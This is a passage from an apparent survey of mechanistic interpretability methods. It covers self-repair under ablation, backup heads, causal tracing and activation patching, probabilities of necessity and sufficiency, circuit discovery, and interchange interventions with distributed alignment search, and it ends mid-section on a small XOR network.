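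In one experiment, researchers gave a language model 1,209 factual prompts and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is the amount the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer when all other components are held at their intact values. The total effect is the change in that logit when the rest of the network can change in response to the ablation. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It would have been larger if ablating a layer had also disrupted later layers.

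When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, later layers compensated in two ways. Attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally reduce the logit of the top answer, reduced it less. Compensation was strongest when middle layers were ablated, where the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The compensation was roughly proportional to the loss. After ablations of layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the two accounted for 92 per cent of the variance.

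*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

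Some of this repair comes from rescaling and involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which reduces the divisor and scales up whatever is left. If the divisor falls by 2 per cent, a logit of 10 rises by about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, but warn that the figure is imprecise.

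Self-repair can also come from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, on over 40 per cent of the tokens where a chosen head mattered most, a single neuron made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

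### Self-repair as a release of opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the cancelling mechanism is general. On their account, components that appear to compensate for an ablation were already opposing the ablated component, and the ablation only releases that opposition.

They tested this in versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of simply deleting the core, Ahmad and colleagues set its activation to

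a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ,

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. At a dose of λ = 1 the core is intact, at 0 it does not distinguish true from false, and at −1 it has the partner's value.

At each dose, they measured how much various later neurons and directions supported the right verdict. To do this, they gave each one its value from the partner statement under the corresponding dose and recorded how far the preference for the right verdict fell. They fitted the results with a straight line,

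E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the strength of its response to the core. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, which makes the unit a counterweight: the stronger the core's signal, the more the unit opposes it. The other 16 reinforced the core.

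For one Gemma neuron on true statements, own was −0.33 and γ was −0.73. The fitted line therefore gives a contribution of −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the core carries no signal and +0.40 when the core is reversed. The line describes the same steady response in all three cases, but an experimenter who compared only the first and last might conclude that the neuron had switched from hindering to helping in order to repair the damage.

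Standard ablations also impose doses that the experimenter did not choose. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so m = 4. For the true statement, Δ = −2, and setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 2(m − 0)/Δ = −4, which pushes the neuron far past its value for "false". For the false statement, the same ablation gives λ = +4, which exaggerates the original signal.

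Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the indirect-object circuit, using two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights, including five backup heads. But one head that normally suppresses names had a slope of −0.89, and no other slope was steeper than −0.13. Most of the compensation therefore came from reduced suppression, and the backup heads contributed much less.

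The evidence for gradual opposition is stronger than for an exact linear law. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, but a curve through the same three points predicted them better. Beyond −1 the responses level off and the lines no longer predict them. Ordinary ablations can fall outside the range from −1 to 1, as mean ablation of one name mover did for 40 per cent of sentence pairs. The researchers tested the four larger models on only one task, with a one-word verdict, and had selected directions linked to words for truth and falsity. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, so the main cause of self-repair may differ between settings.

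Whether later components compensate by switching on or by ceasing to oppose the output, the output falls by the ablated site's contribution minus that compensation. A necessity test can therefore greatly understate how much the site contributed.

### Causes that a removal test misses

Philosophers and lawyers have a similar problem with the "but-for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a case where the test fails, in which lightning and an arsonist's match both start a forest fire and either would have been enough. The fire is overdetermined. In standard usage, according to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), overdetermining causes are those that contribute to an effect without being necessary for it.

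In the other case, called preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the break, even though the bottle would have broken without it.

Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption. The name movers copy "Mary" in the intact run, and their activity keeps the backups from doing the same. Removing the name movers changes the answer very little because the backups then copy "Mary" instead. The small change therefore cannot show that the name movers were unused in the intact run.

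One remedy is to hold the other components at their intact values during the ablation, which prevents the backups from responding. Halpern's definition treats the bottle the same way. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy had not thrown. The bottle then stays whole, which makes Suzy's throw a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause. In general, an event X = x is a cause of an outcome if, with some set of other variables frozen at their actual values, a different value of X would have prevented the outcome. The event and the outcome must also both have happened, and the cause must contain no superfluous parts.

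The table applies four tests to idealized components, each paired with one other. A main component keeps its backup idle, while two equal causes are both active and either alone is enough.

| Test | Main component | Idle backup | One of two equal causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it and let the other respond | answer survives | answer survives | answer survives |
| Remove it and freeze the other at its intact value | answer lost | answer survives | answer survives |
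| Remove it after removing the other | answer lost | answer lost | answer lost |
| Remove the other and freeze this one at its intact value | answer survives | answer lost | answer survives |

Freezing identifies the main component but misses equal causes, because the other cause is frozen in its active state and still produces the answer. Halpern's 2015 definition counts the lightning and the match together as the cause of the fire, and each as part of that cause. The original definition by Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations* (2013), is more permissive because it allows other variables to take values they did not actually have, which is the only way to reveal some causes. If the arsonist had not dropped the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause by itself.

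For a network, this means ablating components in combination. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and larger models have far more. Mueller suggests building up the ablated set one component at a time, each time adding the one that does the most further damage, and also testing whether injecting a component's activation where it is normally absent produces the behaviour. It is unclear how often these searches are needed to find equal causes. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model, since contributions usually add up and removing one normally has at least a small effect. Equal causes could still arise where either of two neurons is enough to drive a later component to its maximum.

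Freezing has a drawback even when the redundancy comes from backups. If the experimenter freezes every other component, only the direct effect remains. The heads that detect the repeated name would appear to do nothing, because they work entirely through later heads. The experimenter has to freeze only the components that compensate for the removal, which requires distinguishing them from the components that pass the signal on.

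Freezing one component while removing another can create a dependence that the intact model does not have. McGrath and colleagues describe a small network in which one component writes x and a later one writes −x, so the output is always 0. If x is 5 and the experimenter freezes the later component at −5, removing the first changes the output from 0 to −5. By Halpern's definition, the first component is a cause of the output being 0, even though the output would have been 0 whatever that component wrote. Halpern discusses a similar case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If the poison is held fixed, the antidote counts as a cause of the person's survival, even though the person would have been in no danger without it. To avoid this result, Halpern adds a condition about how normal the imagined situation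 is. A network with x removed and −5 still in place is abnormal in the same sense, since no input could produce that combination.

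## What restoring a site shows

Ablation tests whether a behaviour needs a site. Two other experiments, one for each kind of sufficiency, test whether the site is enough to produce the behaviour. In both, the site passes if the model gives the right answer.

- Sufficient given the rest: the experimenter copies the site's activation from a clean run, which gives the right answer, into a corrupted run, which does not, and lets the rest of the corrupted run proceed normally.
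- Sufficient alone: the experimenter runs the model on the clean input and ablates everything outside the site or circuit.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use "denoising" for copying a clean activation into a corrupted run and "noising" for the reverse. Noising is a form of resample ablation, so it tests necessity.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues developed causal tracing, the best-known use of denoising, to find where a model recalls facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). The method runs the model three times.

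1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but puts back the clean activation at one site.

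The score is the probability that the restoration recovers:

effect = P(answer | noise, site restored) − P(answer | noise).

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the probability of "Seattle" for this prompt was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 after noise was added. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers at a single token recovered part of that probability. To compare prompts, the paper divides this gain by the total loss, here 0.922. A restoration that raised the probability to 0.5 would score 0.499/0.922, or about 0.54.

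Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.47 per cent. Restoring the residual stream at two places recovered much of this loss. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the prediction is computed from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring a single vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half the loss.

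At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues then restored a residual-stream vector while holding the later MLPs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. The low-layer vectors were therefore sufficient only in combination with the MLPs above them. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject, and they used this result to choose which weights to edit.

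### Corruption, metric and window size

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of factual prompts, but replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, instead of adding noise to it. When they restored MLP outputs, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

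One possible reason is that noise disrupts more than the model's information about the subject. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in the indirect-object task. On clean sentences, the name mover heads gave 58 per cent of their attention to the right name. After noise was added to the repeated name, they gave the two names similar shares, 26 and 21 per cent. Restoring the output of the earlier heads that direct the name movers recovered the full logit difference after replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Noise does not always exaggerate localization, since replacement gave sharper peaks than noise on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

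Replacement only reveals sites that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, Joe Biden replaces Angela Merkel in "Angela Merkel is the leader of". The experiment can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but it will miss any that encode only that the subject is a political leader or that the answer is a country.

The results also depend on the metric. In the factual task with replacement, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLPs across all layers. The total at the last subject token was 4.33 times the total at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Probability does not rise linearly with the logit. If the other logits stay fixed, adding 2 to the answer's logit raises a probability of 0.001 to about 0.007, but a probability of 0.3 to about 0.76.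 Two sites that contribute equally to the logit can therefore have very different scores when measured by probability.

Probability can also hide components that work against the answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. Their test using probability missed a head that suppresses the right name, but the logit difference revealed it. The logit difference can also give false positives. A corrupted model is often confident in the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can narrow the gap between the two logits. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each logit separately.

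The third choice is how many layers to restore together. Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP layer usually had a negligible effect, so they restored ten at a time. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of layers with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer individually. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum. The layers may do something together that none can do alone, or the window may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. In either case, the score measures the effect of restoring the whole window, not the layer at its centre.

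### Why a large enough site always passes

A restoration test becomes meaningless if the site is large enough. Suppose two prompts have the same number of tokens, T. Everything that happens after layer ℓ depends on the residual stream at that layer, so the output is

y = F(h₁, h₂, …, h_T),

where hₜ is the stream at position t and F stands for all the remaining layers. If the experimenter replaces all T vectors with those from the source run, F receives exactly what it received in the source run and returns the source run's output. This is true at every layer, and even in an untrained network. Copying all the vectors from a corrupted run into a clean one reproduces the corrupted output in the same way. Every layer's full stream is therefore both sufficient and necessary, whatever the network has learned.

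Some small sites pass by construction too. Restoring the final vector at the last token recovers the prediction completely, as Meng and colleagues note. The noise affects only the subject's tokens, so restoring their initial vectors undoes the corruption. If the subject is a single token, one vector is enough. The result of causal tracing depends on how the network moves and uses the information only when the restored site lies between these extremes.

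A sufficiency claim therefore needs a limit on the size of the site, much as a readability claim needs a limit on the decoder. It also needs comparison sites of the same size. Causal tracing provides them because the experimenter makes the same kind of patch at every layer and position. For circuits, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend weighing recovered performance against size, so that recovering 80 per cent with 1 per cent of the components is more impressive than recovering 90 per cent with 10 per cent.

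### AND, OR and additive combinations

Noising and denoising can give opposite results for the same component, depending on how it combines with others. Suppose a later component C takes two inputs, A and B, which are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Test | C = A AND B | C = A OR B | C = A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean output | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Corrupted output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupt only A in the clean run | 0 | 1 | 1 |
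| Restore only A in the corrupted run | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is A necessary? | yes | no | for half the output |
| Is A sufficient given the rest? | no | yes | for half the output |

When two inputs combine as an AND, noising detects both and denoising detects neither. For an OR, the reverse is true. Backup heads behave roughly like an OR, but noising still has some effect because self-repair is usually incomplete.

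Chen, Yang and colleagues used this pattern in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) to classify connections between the components of GPT-2 Small. They searched for the indirect-object circuit once with noising and once with denoising. They labelled connections found only with noising as AND, those found only with denoising as OR, and those found with both as additive. They then compared removing one connection into a component with removing two of the same type. Removing a second AND connection did little further damage, removing a single OR connection had little effect, and removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one.

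The results for single removals follow partly from how the labels are defined, since noising is also a kind of removal. The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include additive connections that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the method will mislabel them as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the two circuits about the same size. In the resulting circuits, OR connections into a component almost always came from components with the same function, while AND connections typically came from components with different functions.

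### Pearl's two probabilities

In *Probabilities of causation*, Pearl (1999) defined separate measures of how necessary and how sufficient a cause is. Let X be 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent, and let Y be 1 if the effect occurs and 0 if it does not. Y(X=0) is the value Y would have had if X had been 0. The probability of necessity is

PN = P(Y(X=0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1),

which is the chance that the effect would have failed to occur without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is

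PS = P(Y(X=1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0),

which is the chance that introducing the cause would have produced the effect, given that both were absent. Pearl treats necessity and sufficiency as independent aspects of causation and argues that an explanation of a particular case should use both.

For a network, X = 1 can mean that a site has its clean activation, X = 0 that it has its corrupted activation, and Y = 1 that the model gives the clean answer. PN is then the share of successful clean runs that noising breaks, and PS is the share of failed corrupted runs that denoising repairs. If noising breaks 20 of 100 successful runs and denoising repairs 70 of 100 failed ones, PN is 0.2 and PS is 0.7, which might happen at a site with good backups. An input to an AND has a PN of 1 and a PS of 0, and these values are reversed for an input to an OR.

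The analogy requires several assumptions.

- The site has two possible values and the behaviour has two possible outcomes. The experimenter has to choose one corrupted activation for each prompt and decide what counts as giving the answer. With an additive C, requiring an output of 2 makes A look like an input to an AND, while requiring only 1 makes it look like an input to an OR.
- The patch changes only the site and whatever depends on it. This is easy to arrange in a network.
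- The prompts are representative of the cases that the claim covers.

The causal tracing score also differs from PS. It is an average change in probability, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that the patch repairs half the runs.

A network is easier to study in one respect than the cases Pearl had in mind, because an experimenter can rerun it on the same prompt with only the site changed and observe both outcomes directly. A doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Tian and Pearl (2000) explain in *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification* that data from experiments and observation therefore generally only put bounds on PN and PS. Exact values need further assumptions, such as that the cause never prevents the effect.

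Swapping presence and absence for both the cause and the effect turns the probability of necessity into the probability of sufficiency. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) uses this symmetry to derive the bounds on one from the bounds on the other. In a network, whether a site counts as necessary or sufficient therefore depends on which run the experimenter calls clean. If both inputs to an AND are 0 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, restoring either input to 0 restores the output of 0, while corrupting only one leaves the output unchanged. Each input is now sufficient but not necessary, although the network is the same.

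### Keeping only a circuit

To test whether a circuit is sufficient alone, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the model as a graph G, in which connections carry each component's output to later components. They run the model on a clean input x but overwrite every connection outside the proposed circuit H with its value on a corrupted input x′. The score is

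D_KL(G(x) ‖ H(x, x′)),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's. It is 0 if the two give every token the same probability.

The ACDC algorithm starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. It removes each connection in turn and leaves it out if the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold. In one task, GPT-2 Small had to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

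These 68 connections are sufficient "alone" only for the information that depends on the particular starting year. The corrupted prompts had the same form but a starting year ending in 01, so the other connections still carried everything the two prompts had in common, such as the fact that a number should come next.

A circuit that passes this test may still be incomplete, like the 26-head indirect-object circuit. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit that can match the full model must include every AND and additive connection, but only one connection into each OR gate.

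A site can be sufficient when the rest of the network is running but not sufficient alone. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an idealized circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. Copying the neuron's clean activation into a run on random words restores the answer, because that activation already reflects the information the head copied. Ablating everything except the neuron removes the answer, because no information about "Nobel" reaches the neuron.

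The reverse can happen when a component outside the circuit counteracts the circuit's effect. Suppose component A adds 1 to the answer's score, and a later component N subtracts 1 whenever A is active and a third component, B, is not. In the clean run, A and B are both active, N contributes 0 and the score is 1. In the corrupted run, A and B are both inactive, N again contributes 0 and the score is 0. If the experimenter keeps only A and holds B and N at their corrupted values, the score is still 1, so A is sufficient alone. But if the experimenter restores only A in the corrupted run, B is still inactive, so N subtracts 1 and the score stays at 0.

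### A circuit in a protein model

*Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) used both ablation and circuit-only tests on ESM2-8M, a six-layer transformer that predicts hidden amino acids in proteins. Cells begin almost all proteins with the amino acid methionine. With the first position hidden, the model predicted methionine for 57 of 63 test sequences, including shuffled and random ones.

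They first zeroed each layer's attention and MLP outputs at the hidden position. Only removing the attention output in layer 6 had a widespread effect, stopping the model from predicting methionine in 91 per cent of sequences. Within that layer, removing one head, which attends almost entirely to a marker at the start of the sequence, had this effect in about 65 per cent of sequences. Removing any other head in the layer made little difference.

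A search for the smallest working circuit also found a head in layer 1. Jedryszek and Crook then kept different combinations of the two heads and removed the other components at the hidden position.

| What they kept | Sequences with methionine as the top prediction (%) |
|---|---|
| The layer-6 head | 5 |
| The layer-1 head | 50 |
| Both outputs, added without letting one head influence the other | 15 |
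| Both heads, with the layer-1 output able to influence the layer-6 head | 100 |

The ablations located the head that writes the prediction. The circuit-only tests showed that this head can do almost nothing without earlier components, because the layer-1 head helps form the signal that directs the later head's attention to the start marker.

Even the two heads were not really sufficient alone, because the rest of the model still worked normally at every other position. When Jedryszek and Crook removed components at all positions, the attention in layers 1 and 6 no longer produced methionine for any sequence. The smallest circuit then usually consisted of the attention in layer 6 and the MLPs in layers 1, 2 and 4, which prepare the vectors at the start marker and the hidden position.

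Isolating the circuit also changed its behaviour elsewhere. When the hidden amino acid was in the middle of a protein, the full model never predicted methionine in this test, but the isolated circuit did so 41 per cent of the time. Jedryszek and Crook conclude that other circuits normally override it there. A patching experiment supports this explanation. In sequences that repeat a single amino acid, the model predicts that amino acid instead of methionine, and copying in the layer-6 head's activation from successful runs never changed the prediction to methionine. But they have not identified the other circuits, and zeroing so many components creates abnormal activations that could account for some of the 41 per cent.

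## Matching a network to an algorithm by swapping activations

Ablation and restoration can show that a site matters for an answer without showing which variable it carries, as with the leading attention head in Quirke's study of clock arithmetic.

To test a claim about a variable, an experimenter can write an algorithm that uses it, then change the variable in the algorithm and the corresponding site in the network. If the two systems respond the same way to all such changes, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes this relation as a foundation for interpretability research and describes activation patching, ablation, causal tracing and steering as special cases of it.

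### The equality task

Psychologists use a puzzle with two pairs of objects to study abstract reasoning. The answer is true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, so AABB and ABCD are true and AABC is false. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that humans and chimpanzees can solve it, but that other primates have not shown that they can.

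Suppose a network has learned the task. To find out how it does so, an experimenter would take these steps.

1. Propose an algorithm with intermediate variables. Here E1 is "the first pair is equal", E2 is "the second pair is equal", and the output is true when E1 = E2.
2. Choose an alignment map, the function that says which part of an activation stands for E1 and which for E2.
3. Run the algorithm on a base input, but give E1 the value it has on a source input. Record the output.
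4. Run the network on the same base input, but copy in the part of the activation that stands for E1 from the source run.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with many pairs of inputs.

Steps 3 to 5 are an interchange intervention. E1 and E2 are both true for the base input, AABB, and both false for the source input, ABCD. Replacing only E1 with its value from the source makes E1 false and leaves E2 true, so the algorithm predicts "false", although the answer to both original inputs is "true".

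| Base | Source | Base answer | Source answer | Predicted answer after swapping E1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | ABCD | true | true | false |
| ABCC | AABC | false | false | true |
| AABB | AABC | true | false | true |
| AABB | ABCC | true | false | false |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. If it gives that answer after three of these four swaps, its IIA is 0.75.

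Restoring an output is weaker evidence, because swapping in any site that carries the source run's answer can restore it, even if that site is a layer's entire state. In the first two rows of the table, the source run's answer would be wrong. To pass, the swap has to change the first pair's result but not the second's, and the later layers have to combine the two.

A single success is still weak evidence, since a patch that merely disrupts the network could also turn "true" into "false". The experimenter therefore needs a mixture of swaps, including some that should leave the answer unchanged. If equal and unequal pairs are equally common and independent, a site with no effect on the output and a site that carries only the final answer both have an IIA of 0.5, so a score near 0.5 is no evidence for the algorithm.

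### Finding the right directions

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of a network with a simple alignment map. They built it by hand for inputs of 0 or 1, and two of its neurons compute

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1).

The neurons h1 and h2 are both 0 if the first two inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The map can therefore assign these two neurons to E1, with E1 true when h1 = h2. Another two neurons represent E2 in the same way.

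Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes "p and q". It represents true as 1 and false as 0, and its two hidden neurons are

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q.

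The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1. If the base input has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source input has p = 1 and q = 1, swapping in the source's p should change the output to "true". But replacing h1 with its source value of 0.60 gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is still "false".

The two neurons hold p and q rotated by 20 degrees, so neither variable is stored in a single neuron. Rotating the activation back gives the coordinates (p, q), which are (0, 1) in the base run. If the experimenter replaces the first coordinate with 1 and undoes the rotation, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network answers "true".

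Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation when the experimenter doesn't know it in advance. For one variable, the new activation is

h_new = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source),

where R rotates the activation, P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable, and P₀ keeps all the others. The experimenter chooses the layer and the number of coordinates. Gradient descent then adjusts R to make the network's outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm's predictions. The network's own weights stay fixed.

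Geiger and Wu's team tested DAS on a three-layer network that had learned the equality task perfectly. They represented each object as a random vector and checked the network on objects it had not seen in training. They compared three algorithms that solve the task. One computes both equalities before combining them, one computes only the first equality before the final step, and one stores only the identity of the first object. The table gives results for a network with 16 neurons per layer and the largest subspaces they tried for that network.

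| Algorithm and method | IIA at layer 1 | IIA at layer 2 | IIA at layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities, DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Both equalities, search over groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| First equality only, DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object, DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The algorithm with both equalities matched the network perfectly at layer 1, but only when the search could rotate the activations. By layer 3 the score was no better than for a site carrying only the final answer, perhaps because the network had already combined the two equalities. These figures are the best of three training runs and were measured on the same swaps that DAS trained on, so they measure how well a rotation can fit those swaps rather than how well it generalizes.

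Geiger and colleagues also tested DAS on networks with random weights, which performed at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA when the hidden layers were small, but it did when they were orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A large enough random network contains some useful structure that even a rotation can find.

### What a high score means

An IIA near 1 means that the algorithm predicts the network's output under the tested swaps. It doesn't show whether the network has already computed the variable at that site.

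Geiger and colleagues encountered this difference in BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". At layer 9, DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies the other, with an IIA of 1.00. But a second search inside that subspace split it into separate representations of the two words, with an IIA of 0.98. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the first test could not distinguish a representation of the relation from representations of the two words. In the equality network, the same check for the first object's identity inside the subspace for the first equality gave an IIA of only 0.51, which supports the view that layer 1 represents the equality itself.

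To conclude that a network carries out the algorithm at the proposed site, a researcher needs several more premises.

- The tested swaps are representative of those the claim covers.
- The alignment map finds a variable that the network already represents, instead of constructing one.
- No incompatible algorithm or alignment fits equally well.
- The swap works through the same route as the network's ordinary computation, which can fail even with linear maps, as *Parasite Features* (2026) reports.

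Two results from 2025 challenge the second and third premises.

### Maps that do the work themselves

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a logic circuit that shows how an alignment map can construct a variable. One unit, D1, computes whether the objects in the first pair are equal. Another, D2, computes the answer to the whole task directly from the four objects, and the output copies D2. Changing D1 has no effect on the output, so the circuit doesn't use D1 to solve the task.

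A suitable map can nevertheless make the circuit match the algorithm with both equalities. The map sets E1 to D1 and makes E2 true when D1 and D2 have the same value. For AABB, D1 and D2 are both true, so E1 and E2 are correctly both true. For ABCD, D1 is false and D2 is true, so E1 and E2 are correctly both false.

Swapping E1 from ABCD into AABB gives "E1 false, E2 true", which the map has to turn back into values of D1 and D2. D1 becomes false, and D2 must have the same value as D1 because E2 is true. The output is therefore "false", as the algorithm predicts. But the map produced this answer by changing D2, even though the circuit never computes D2 from D1.

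Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations.

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it.
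- The network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

The second assumption is plausible for transformers. Sutter and colleagues proved it for random initial weights, and the result by Nikolaou and colleagues described earlier extends it to trained models. The third assumption can fail in models whose final layer is too narrow to make every token the top prediction, although this seems rare in practice.

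The proof constructs a map in which every coordinate identifies the complete activation. This is possible because there are only countably many activations, and a coordinate can be any real number. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source run while the others still identify the base run. If no ordinary run produces this combination, the map can turn it back into any unused activation, and the proof chooses one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

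Such a map needs to contain the algorithm's answer for every swap and information about how the rest of the network will respond. The map's success, like an unrestricted decoder's, is little evidence of how the network computes its answer.

### Tests with learned nonlinear maps

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data. It also doesn't apply to untrained networks, since they don't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues investigated both questions in experiments comparing groups of neurons, rotations like those in DAS, and nonlinear maps made from reversible neural networks.

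They first trained a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer on the equality task. With rotations, the IIA for both equalities fell sharply by layer 3, much as in the original DAS study, but with nonlinear maps it was nearly perfect at every layer. The conclusion that the equalities are in the early layers therefore depended on using a linear map. Even in an untrained network, the most complex nonlinear map reached an IIA above 80 per cent.

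The algorithm that stores the first object was much harder to match. Its IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every type of map, even though the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two that produced the same activation, so missing information probably wasn't the reason. The nonlinear map could memorise a small training set, scoring above 99 per cent on the 1,000 swaps it was trained on. When trained on 1.28 million swaps, it never exceeded 55 per cent even on the training set, apparently because it lacked the capacity to fit that many.

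They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names in a sentence came in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm used this variable to choose between the two names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with nonlinear maps at the middle layer, untrained models of every size reached almost perfect IIA on held-out sentences.

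Sutter and colleagues tracked the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but the most complex map achieved nearly perfect IIA from the start, so high IIA with that map was no evidence that the model had learned the algorithm. With rotations, IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

### Many explanations for one small network

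Limiting the power of the map does not guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to let them systematically check a very large number of possible explanations.

One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Many algorithms can do this. One computes "a or b" and "not both a and b", then returns true if both hold. Another computes "a but not b" and "b but not a", then returns true if either holds. These algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables.

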